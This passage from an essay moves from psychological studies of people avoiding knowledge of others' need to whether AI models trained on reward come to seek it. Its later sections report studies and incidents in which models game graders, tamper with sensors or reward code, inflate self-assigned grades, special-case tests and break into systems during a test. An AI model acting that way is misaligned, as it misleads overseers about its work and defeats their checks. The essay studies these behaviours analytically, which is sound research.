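The dispute about oneness matters less for the proxy-satisfaction problem than the dispute about distress or mood. Someone who helps her homeless brother because she sees him as part of herself may not be selfless, but she gains nothing by looking away, because he would still be homeless. If she instead wants to relieve her own distress or bad mood, she can do that while he stays on the street.

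### Choosing not to know

Participants in the escape experiments had no choice about learning of the victim's need. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang gave people that choice in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). In each pair, one student chose between two ways of paying herself and her anonymous partner. In the ordinary version, option A paid her $6 and her partner $1, and option B paid each of them $5. Fourteen of the 19 students who made the choice (74%) chose B.

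In the hidden version, the student's own payments were the same, but there was an even chance that her partner's were reversed. She could find out for free by clicking a button.

| | Student receives | Partner receives, original case | Partner receives, reversed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Fourteen of 32 students (44%) didn't click. Of the 16 in the original case, only six (38%) chose B, although they could have had the same information as the first group.

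Simply caring about the partner can't explain both results. Suppose a student values each dollar her partner receives as much as w dollars of her own. In the ordinary version, she chooses B if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, which means w is above 1/4. In the hidden version, her best choice without clicking is A, worth 6 + 3w on average. If she clicks, she can take B in the original case and A in the reversed case, worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Clicking is therefore also better whenever w is above 1/4. Anyone generous enough to choose B when informed should click, so about three-quarters of the students should have clicked. Only 56% did, so some people who act fairly when they know the consequences must prefer not to know them.

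These were small groups, but *Ignorance by Choice*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, found the same pattern with a smaller average effect. It combined 22 research reports with more than 6,500 participants. When people could avoid learning how their choices affected others, 40% did, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. People who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose generously than people who received the information automatically, which suggests that those who care more are more likely to seek it.

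People also avoid being asked for help. *Avoiding the Ask* (James Andreoni, Justin Rao and Hannah Trachtman, 2017) reports a field experiment at a supermarket near Boston during the Salvation Army's Christmas collection. Collectors stood at one or both main entrances. Some only rang a bell, and others also asked shoppers to give. Asking increased the number of givers by more than half. But when a collector at one entrance asked, roughly a third of the shoppers who would have passed her went another way.

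Some of these shoppers may have been in a hurry, or disliked saying no to someone's face. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that people know a direct request will arouse their empathy and lead them to give, so they avoid being asked. The psychologist Laura Shaw, with Batson and Matthew Todd, found similar avoidance in a 1994 laboratory study. Participants could choose to hear either an emotional or a more detached version of a homeless man's appeal. They were less likely to choose the emotional version if they knew beforehand that they would have a chance to help him and that helping would take a lot of time.

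Avoiding an appeal differs from muting an alarm if the person doesn't yet care about the cause. Hibbard refuses methamphetamine because it would give him desires he doesn't now want to have, and a shopper who avoids the collector may be refusing a new concern for the same reason. But a shopper who already worries about the poor and takes the other door to keep the worry out of mind is muting an alarm. An observer couldn't tell the two shoppers apart just by watching them avoid the collector.

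### Sympathy as a reward

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, tries to explain both helping and avoidance with a single mechanism. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner whose inborn circuits issue rewards, by which he means signals inside the brain and not things like food or money. *Sympathy reward* is positive when a friend or an admired person seems happy and negative when that person seems to suffer. Relieving a friend's suffering ends the negative reward, but so does anything else that stops the circuit from responding. Byrnes lists five ways this can happen:

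1. The onlooker doesn't pay attention to the sufferer.
2. She pays attention but doesn't instinctively see a person, perhaps because she focuses on a deformity or thinks of the sufferer as an automaton.
3. She sees the sufferer as an enemy, which can make the suffering feel good.
4. She sees the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens sympathy but doesn't end it.
5. She feels that the sufferer is doing well when this isn't true.

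These can simply be mistakes, but Byrnes argues that people also have a motive to bring them about, because each makes the onlooker feel better. The easiest is to look away and think about something else. Batson and Shaw similarly say that when helping demands too much, a person may deny the need or think less of the victim. This doesn't achieve the person's altruistic goal, but it removes the empathy behind it.

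Byrnes asks why people don't always look away. Part of his answer is *approval reward*, the pleasure of having others think well of you, or of imagining that they do. Anxiety can also force people's attention back to a problem they would rather forget, and love and a general interest in other people may keep them looking.

Approval reward can explain why people would rather not know. Byrnes notes that if Alice doesn't know Bob is suffering, her failure to help reveals almost nothing about how much she cares, but if she is talking to him and leaves without helping, it counts against her. The student who doesn't click and the shopper who takes the other door both avoid an encounter where others could judge them or they could judge themselves. Byrnes doesn't discuss these experiments, but his account fits them well.

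Sympathy reward also allows proxy satisfaction when the helper never looks away from the other person. The reward depends on how happy that person seems, so it gives the helper some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put him in an experience machine against his will. Byrnes thinks approval reward usually prevents this.

On Byrnes's account, people can learn a desire through reward without wanting the reward itself. He uses "desire" to mean a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. A student could therefore want Elaine to be safe for Elaine's own sake, even if sympathy reward had taught the student to want it. But he adds that a desire fades if it stops predicting reward, so concern for someone out of sight can last only if the reward continues while that person is out of sight.

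### The spider and the closed eyes

Byrnes uses the example of a large spider to explain how this could work. Inborn circuits can detect a spider in view because they respond to simple visual patterns, such as a skittering movement. They can't directly detect that a spider is behind the person, because she knows this only through concepts she has learned. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, closing her eyes would end her distress.

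Byrnes proposes that the brain generalises from visible spiders to hidden ones before it issues the reward. The belief that a spider is near then triggers real discomfort, so a learner who closes her eyes doesn't conclude that hidden spiders are harmless. If the resemblance between hidden and visible spiders affected only her expectations, she might avoid both at first, but she would soon find that nothing unpleasant happens when the spider is out of view and stop worrying about it.

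*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), an earlier post by Byrnes, describes a possible mechanism. A part of the brain he calls a short-term predictor learns which thoughts go with the inborn reaction to spiders. Later, the thought of a spider can set off the reaction by itself. Byrnes suggests that often thinking about spiders when none is in view doesn't weaken this link, because the predictor learns only while the person is attending to what she sees. When she imagines or remembers a spider, the brain uses the prediction but doesn't correct it.

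The illustrative numbers below show what this achieves and what it leaves unsolved. For the person, full fear has a disutility of 10, leaving the room has a disutility of 1, and closing her eyes has none. Where fear depends on belief, its disutility is 10 times the probability she assigns to the spider being there.

| | Fear depends on sight | Fear depends on belief, and she is 90% sure | Fear depends on belief, and she talks herself down to 5% |
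|---|---|---|---|
| Close her eyes | 0 | −9 | −0.5 |
| Leave the room | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If her fear depends on whether she believes the spider is there, closing her eyes no longer helps, so she leaves. But if she can change her belief instead, by persuading herself that the spider has probably gone, staying becomes the better choice again, even though the spider may still be there.

Byrnes extends the mechanism to sympathy. Inborn circuits respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person, and a predictor lets the thought of an absent friend produce the same response. For someone to stay concerned about a friend who is out of sight, the response must carry over from seeing that she is in trouble to believing it, and must survive long absences. The person must also keep thinking about the friend and resist comforting beliefs about her, and the carry-over doesn't ensure either.

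Much of this is conjecture, although common experience shows that people can fear a spider they can't see and worry about a friend who is far away. Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors, but calls his specific account of compassion speculative and "oversimplified at best". When a reader suggested experiments to test his ideas about social emotions, he doubted that most would be worth doing, because he could easily explain either result. He also acknowledged the risk of inventing explanations after the fact. His account can explain the experiments on helping and avoidance, but they don't confirm it, because it could probably have explained different results too.

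### When concern lasts

The best evidence that people want to help others, rather than just relieve their own distress, comes from those who already feel sympathy for a particular person and can help without too much hardship. Most of them help even when they could leave, and the memory experiment suggests that expecting to forget doesn't change this. They also want news of the person even when it may well be bad. Most participants in the early experiments were students making a single decision, often in Batson's own laboratory, so the results provide little evidence about how long such concern lasts.

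People who feel sympathy may still not help if helping is unpleasant enough. In a 1983 experiment by Batson's group, the shocks were more severe, and participants who felt mainly empathy behaved more like those who felt mainly distress, helping less when they could leave. Batson and Shaw's theory allows for this because other motives can outweigh an altruistic one, so people with altruistic motives may still often fail to help. Batson (2009) also writes that "much helping is not altruistically motivated".

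Concern is much less reliable before sympathy has arisen, when a person can still decide what to find out. The 40% who avoid information and the shoppers who change doors act at this stage. Giving people the information automatically makes them more generous on average. But it works partly by removing an excuse, so some of the extra generosity will probably disappear once people can avoid the information again. Concern is most likely to last in people who choose to get the information themselves.

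## Whether training on a signal produces agents that seek it

On Byrnes's account of sympathy, reward can teach a person to care about a friend without making her care about the reward. The argument that a capable agent will take over its reward signal assumes that a machine trained on reward will instead come to want reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that there is no general reason to expect this.

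### What reward strengthens

Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in her brain, which then identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. She had been thinking about her friends, the way to the shop and getting out her wallet. If she wasn't thinking about reward, this process doesn't strengthen a desire for it. Had she been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", her brain would have strengthened that thought, and over time she might have come to care about reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this can lead to wireheading, but thinks it is only one of the ways values can form.

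He applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's calculations at those moments are probably about trash, so pressing the button strengthens those calculations. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it wants the trash put away, it also has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee becoming a machine that neglects trash, and Hibbard refuses methamphetamine on the same grounds.

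Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that even if training keeps whatever earns the most reward, it won't necessarily produce such agents. Evolution selected people for reproducing, for example, yet most people don't make reproduction their overriding aim. And if an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for seeking the goal or red objects as for seeking reward.

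The agent that Cohen and colleagues describe already wants reward, so it experiments to find out what its reward depends on. An agent that wanted red objects would not have that motive.

Textbook theorems show that some learning methods eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent explores everything. In the real world, an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. Someone who has never taken cocaine isn't driven to seek it out, however rewarding it would be.

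Turner concedes that some people do care about reward itself. He expects most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure, unless they are really hungry. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but not as their main aim. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without using a model of the world.

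Turner had also not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. Such a model has already learned from text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward, so it may produce thoughts about reward from the start, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he had believed.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

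In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano argued in reply to Turner that if a system understands the world well, the rule "choose whatever I expect to lead to reward" will tend to earn more reward than the rule "try to complete the task", so training should favour it over time. Suppose graders misjudge one task in twenty, in ways that a model can predict. A model that always does the task properly earns its reward 95% of the time, while one that gives the graders what they will reward earns it every time, so training favours the reward-seeking model whenever the two act differently.

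Christiano thought that training would lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Byrnes answered that they may match closely in the first few examples. By the time they diverge, the agent may already want the task done, or the reward, or both, and it is hard to predict which. He added that a small advantage in reward might not determine what the agent comes to want, because other features of the training method can favour one way of thinking over another.

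A toy model in the post *Physics of RL* makes the dispute more precise. It classifies each attempt at a task by whether the agent reasons about how to get reward. If p is the probability that it does, its expected reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × l

where r is the average reward of attempts that involve such reasoning, and l is the average reward of attempts that rely only on skills specific to the task. Training changes p, r and l together.

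Suppose the agent reasons about reward in only 1% of its attempts, and that r is 0.6 and l is 0.4. Reasoning about reward helps, but it happens too rarely for training to reinforce it much. The agent practices task-specific skill in the other 99% of attempts. If both are equally easy to learn, l at first rises 120 times as fast as p, measured in log-odds. Once l reaches r, reasoning about reward no longer helps, and p stops rising.

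Training the agent on many different tasks can change the result. The habit of asking what the grader will reward may help with both mazes and sonnets, while skill at mazes doesn't help with writing sonnets. If that habit carries over completely and the specific skills don't carry over at all, every task adds to the pressure on p. With 120 tasks, p and l initially improve at the same rate. More varied training therefore favours reward-seeking in this model, and the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed for p to improve as fast as l.

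This is a plausible reason to expect trouble from modern AI systems, which are trained on a huge range of tasks. But it relies on the assumptions that reasoning about reward transfers well, that specific skills transfer poorly, and that the two are separate. One commenter suggested that if reasoning about reward works only by drawing on skill at each task, training shouldn't favour it. The post says not to take its details too seriously and calls for experiments. It also notes that an agent can earn high reward without any concept of reward, for instance by memorising a good action for every situation in training.

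### What each view predicts

As long as reward and task completion coincide, an agent that seeks reward behaves like one that seeks to complete the task. It may also behave like an agent that seeks neither. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

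The differences appear when circumstances change. Here are three versions of the trash robot.

| | It can press the reward button itself | It knows the button no longer works | Someone has moved the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the trash put away | Leaves the button alone | Keeps tidying | Looks for the can |
| Wants reward | Presses it, if it expects to get away with it | Stops tidying | Looks for the can |
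| Has only learned a routine | Depends on the routine | Keeps tidying | Takes the trash to the old spot |

In his reply, Christiano predicts that capable agents will increasingly behave like the robot in the second row. Turner expects something closer to the first or third row, but he doesn't claim that the agent's aims will be those its designers intended. For example, a robot that has only learned a routine can still leave trash on the floor.

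An observer can't tell from any single column which robot they are watching. A robot might press the button because it once bumped into the button and training strengthened the movement. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

### Watering tomatoes

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published a set of gridworlds for testing the safety of learning agents. One of them contains a very simple form of sensor tampering. An agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but when it stands on a tile with a bucket, every plant looks watered, even the dry ones. The observed score counts the plants that look watered and the true score counts those that are, so standing on the tile raises only the observed score.

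*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converted these worlds to text and tested four language models on them. Each model played 100 games of up to 50 steps. The maximum scores are estimates.

| | Observed score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
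| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |
| Maximum | about 55 | about 15 | |

The models with the highest observed scores had the lowest true scores. Anyone who chose a gardener by the observed score would have picked the worst of the four, although the top three differed little in how well they watered.

The gap doesn't prove that the models were seeking reward, because the prompts didn't tell them what the task was. Each model was given only a grid of characters, the character that represented the model, and a list of possible moves. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the rest so that models wouldn't repeat safe behaviour they remembered from published descriptions of these worlds.

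A model could have ended up on the bucket tile for several reasons. It might have worked out the scoring and gone for the easy points. It might have guessed that the plants needed water, seen them all suddenly look healthy, and concluded that it had finished. Or it might have been wandering around. The scores are weak evidence against deliberate reward-seeking, since a model that understood the tile and wanted a high observed score could have come much closer to 55 than GPT-5-mini, which got about a quarter of that.

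Qwen3-235B-Instruct's identical scores show that it gained nothing from the bucket, but not that it avoided the bucket on principle. Its true score was only a third of the maximum. Another world has a tile that may shut the agent down, and tests whether the agent tampers with that mechanism. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent true score there by mistake. It took the tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and concluded after the shutdown that the object "must have been picked up". Misreading a tile can also make a model look as if it is tampering.

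Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of stating the task in only one world, Boat Race, where the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction but its true score depends on its progress around the track. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its true score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without being told, so Çağatan and Zhao conclude that unclear instructions weren't the main problem. But the 31-point gain from stating the goal suggests that much of the first model's failure came from not knowing what to do. The tomato gap might not persist if the task were stated there too.

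### What further training did

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four of the worlds, excluding the tomato garden. A model made four attempts from each starting position, and training reinforced what it did in the attempts that scored above the average of the four.

Before training, the models did badly on both scores and showed no gap of this kind, but training produced one. In one world, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, though the shortcut always lowers the true score. In that world, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed score of about 40 and a true score of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached an observed score of about 22 and a true score near 0, because they stepped on and off the same arrow instead of going round the track.

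The loop didn't earn more points than the intended route. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and had an observed score of 24.07. A model that cared only about points and understood the track would therefore have had no reason to prefer the loop.

According to Çağatan and Zhao, the trained models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to strengthen. If a model completed a lap in only one attempt in 10,000, about one in every 2,500 groups of four attempts would contain a lap, but every group would contain loops that scored a little better than the other attempts.

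In a similar case, the agent has to cross an island. It loses a point with each step, and walking into the water ends the game. Most of the trained models learned to head for the water because they lost fewer points by drowning quickly than by wandering about. Reaching the goal would have earned them about 45 points.

Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves and more precise feedback on individual steps all failed to fix the problems they were tested on. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' strong initial tendency to maximise reward. But the models on the island passed up a much larger reward, so training seems instead to have locked in the first behaviour that worked. This fits Turner's account of reward. The designer still has a problem, because training on the signal improved the signal more than the concern it stood for.

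### Models that grade themselves

Tampering is easier for a model that controls its own score. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first work out when it pays. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and they make three assumptions:

- One action always brings an observed reward of 1, whatever the state of the world.
- No honest action brings an expected reward of more than some number r, which is below 1.
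- The tampering action is always available.

Let γ be the factor by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward, so that 0.9 makes the next step's reward worth 90% as much as this one's. An agent that always tampers gets

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that works honestly for one step and then has the best possible future gets at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

The difference is at least 1 − r, which is always positive. If honest work earns at most 0.8, each honest step leaves the agent at least 0.2 worse off, no matter how much it discounts future reward.

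The result is simple because it assumes that tampering can't fail and that nobody notices or punishes it, so nothing makes tampering unattractive. Most agents don't face these conditions, but a model rewarded according to the grade it gives itself can, because it can always give itself full marks.

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories in one sentence. They used three setups. In the first, an external measure of the answer set the reward. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the third, the model's grade was its reward. The second and third setups used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward.

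The effect was greatest for summaries. When Llama's own grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. With external scoring, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and letting the grade set the reward added roughly 0.37.

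For film reviews, grade inflation was only about 0.20 when the grade set the reward, and near zero or negative when it didn't. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate their grades sooner when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is likely to bring less reward. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got about 75% of the answers right, so a model can learn to do a task and to overstate its results at the same time.

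These results show that giving a model control over its score can make the score useless as a measure, but not that the model wanted a high score. Training rewarded high grades directly, so it would have strengthened the habit of writing them even in a model with no idea what the grades were for. Turner would predict the same result. The reward no longer depended on the answer, which would explain the low accuracy.

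Africa and Ting expect a different problem in more capable models. Such a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, because it understands that people will use them to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Keeping the grade separate from the reward wouldn't prevent that.

### From gaming to tampering

In an older experiment, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues tested whether language models that learn minor gaming will go on to tamper with their reward. They trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious gaming. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. When the models then had access to the program that calculated their reward, they occasionally rewrote it, although they had never been trained to do so.

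The models tampered with their reward in less than 1% of trials. This fits Turner's view, since a system that mainly sought reward should have tampered much more often. But the models did so without being directly trained to, and neither retraining them not to game nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. The models are now well out of date, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest, as evidence that gaming can generalise to tampering.

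In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the quality of this experiment and 18 other studies. They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it measured all of it, and whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible". This label describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is.

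The rating rests on only two studies. Uuk and colleagues worry mainly that the series of tasks in Denison's study was artificial and that nothing like it may occur in ordinary training. In the other study, from 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues asked models to beat a strong chess program, and some models altered the stored position instead of winning on the board. Uuk and colleagues thought this study measured what it set out to measure, but they questioned its prompts and noted that it tried few variations of them. They conclude that models can behave in these ways, but that neither study shows how readily they would in normal use.

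Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, so they may have included too many with striking results. The studies they assessed were also all published by August 2025 and tested models that are now at least a generation old.

### Reports from ordinary use and testing

Developers and outside testers have since seen many cases of gaming that they did not set out to produce. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that returned the expected answers to particular tests instead of solving the general problem. In the same year, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, found that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster, it sometimes returned an answer that the scoring code had already computed. METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this, and its answer was no. Misunderstanding therefore explains that case poorly, though a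 strong habit could still explain it.

Cheating now makes these systems harder to measure. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

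These cases partly answer Uuk and colleagues' question, since nobody had designed a series of tasks to teach the models to cheat. They are weaker evidence about motives, because a model that writes code to satisfy a test might be seeking the reward, or it might have learned that coding consists of passing tests.

Sometimes a model's written reasoning seems to reveal its motive. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. They add that several leading models have reasoned about graders during training without special prompting. They also report that Anthropic detected signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled.

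Reasoning about reward seems to become more common with training. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes how it changed while a model was trained only to improve its abilities. More training of this kind also increased such reasoning in models that had already been through safety training, though nobody had investigated this in depth.

However, a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it acts as it does. A model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, or mention the grader and then do something else. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning about their situation became so elaborate that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in training.

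### How to tell seeking from habit

A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark and colleagues do this by training the model further on invented articles, textbooks and other documents that present the new belief as fact, since the model may not believe what a prompt tells it.

Even then, teaching the model one new belief isn't enough to show why its behaviour changes. Suppose the documents say that graders prefer one of two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts using it. The model may be trying to please the grader, it may have inferred that users like that style, or the documents may just have made the style more familiar. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies. One learns that the grader prefers style A and the developer prefers style B, and the other learns the reverse. The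 *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses style A than the second does, in percentage points. The figures below show how three idealised models would score.

| What determines the model's style | Use of A when the grader prefers A | Use of A when the developer prefers A | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| What the developer wants | 0% | 100% | −100 |
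| Habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The average gap in comparisons among the developer, the user and a fictional law stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then finds it can't complete its task without the tool. The early version of o3 behaved much the same whatever it believed the grader rewarded, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

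The measure was checked on models whose tendencies were already known. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a version of Kimi K2.5 that had developed a weaker tendency to exploit such flaws.

These experiments are the best evidence so far for Christiano's side of the argument. Training on reward made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about what would be rewarded, which Turner's account doesn't predict. But the trend comes from one training run, and developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also defines reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does, as sensitivity to beliefs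 about the grader's preferences. The tests measured which of two conflicting sets of preferences a model would follow, and didn't offer it reward for leaving the work undone.

Researchers could run that test in the tomato garden. They would tell a model that the plants need water and that the bucket changes only how the plants look. The model would have time to water the plants or reach the bucket, but not both. One copy of the model would learn from documents saying that graders calculate the score from the picture, and the other from documents saying that graders check the soil.

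| | Score comes from the picture | Score comes from the soil |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the plants watered | Waters them | Waters them |
| Wants a high score | Goes to the bucket | Waters them |
| Goes to the bucket out of habit | Goes to the bucket | Goes to the bucket |

A model that used the bucket only because it misunderstood the task should stop once it has the instructions. To check that it understands them, the researchers could first ask it which plants would still be dry after it stepped on the tile. They could then repeat the experiment on successive versions from the same training run to see whether any preference for the bucket grew with training, and whether it grew only in the copy that believed the picture set the score.

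Even this would not show why a model wanted the score. It might value the score for its own sake, or want it only to avoid further training that would change its other aims. A model with either motive would go to the bucket in the garden. To tell the motives apart, the researchers would have to convince the model that nobody would ever train it again, then see whether it still left the plants dry to get the score.
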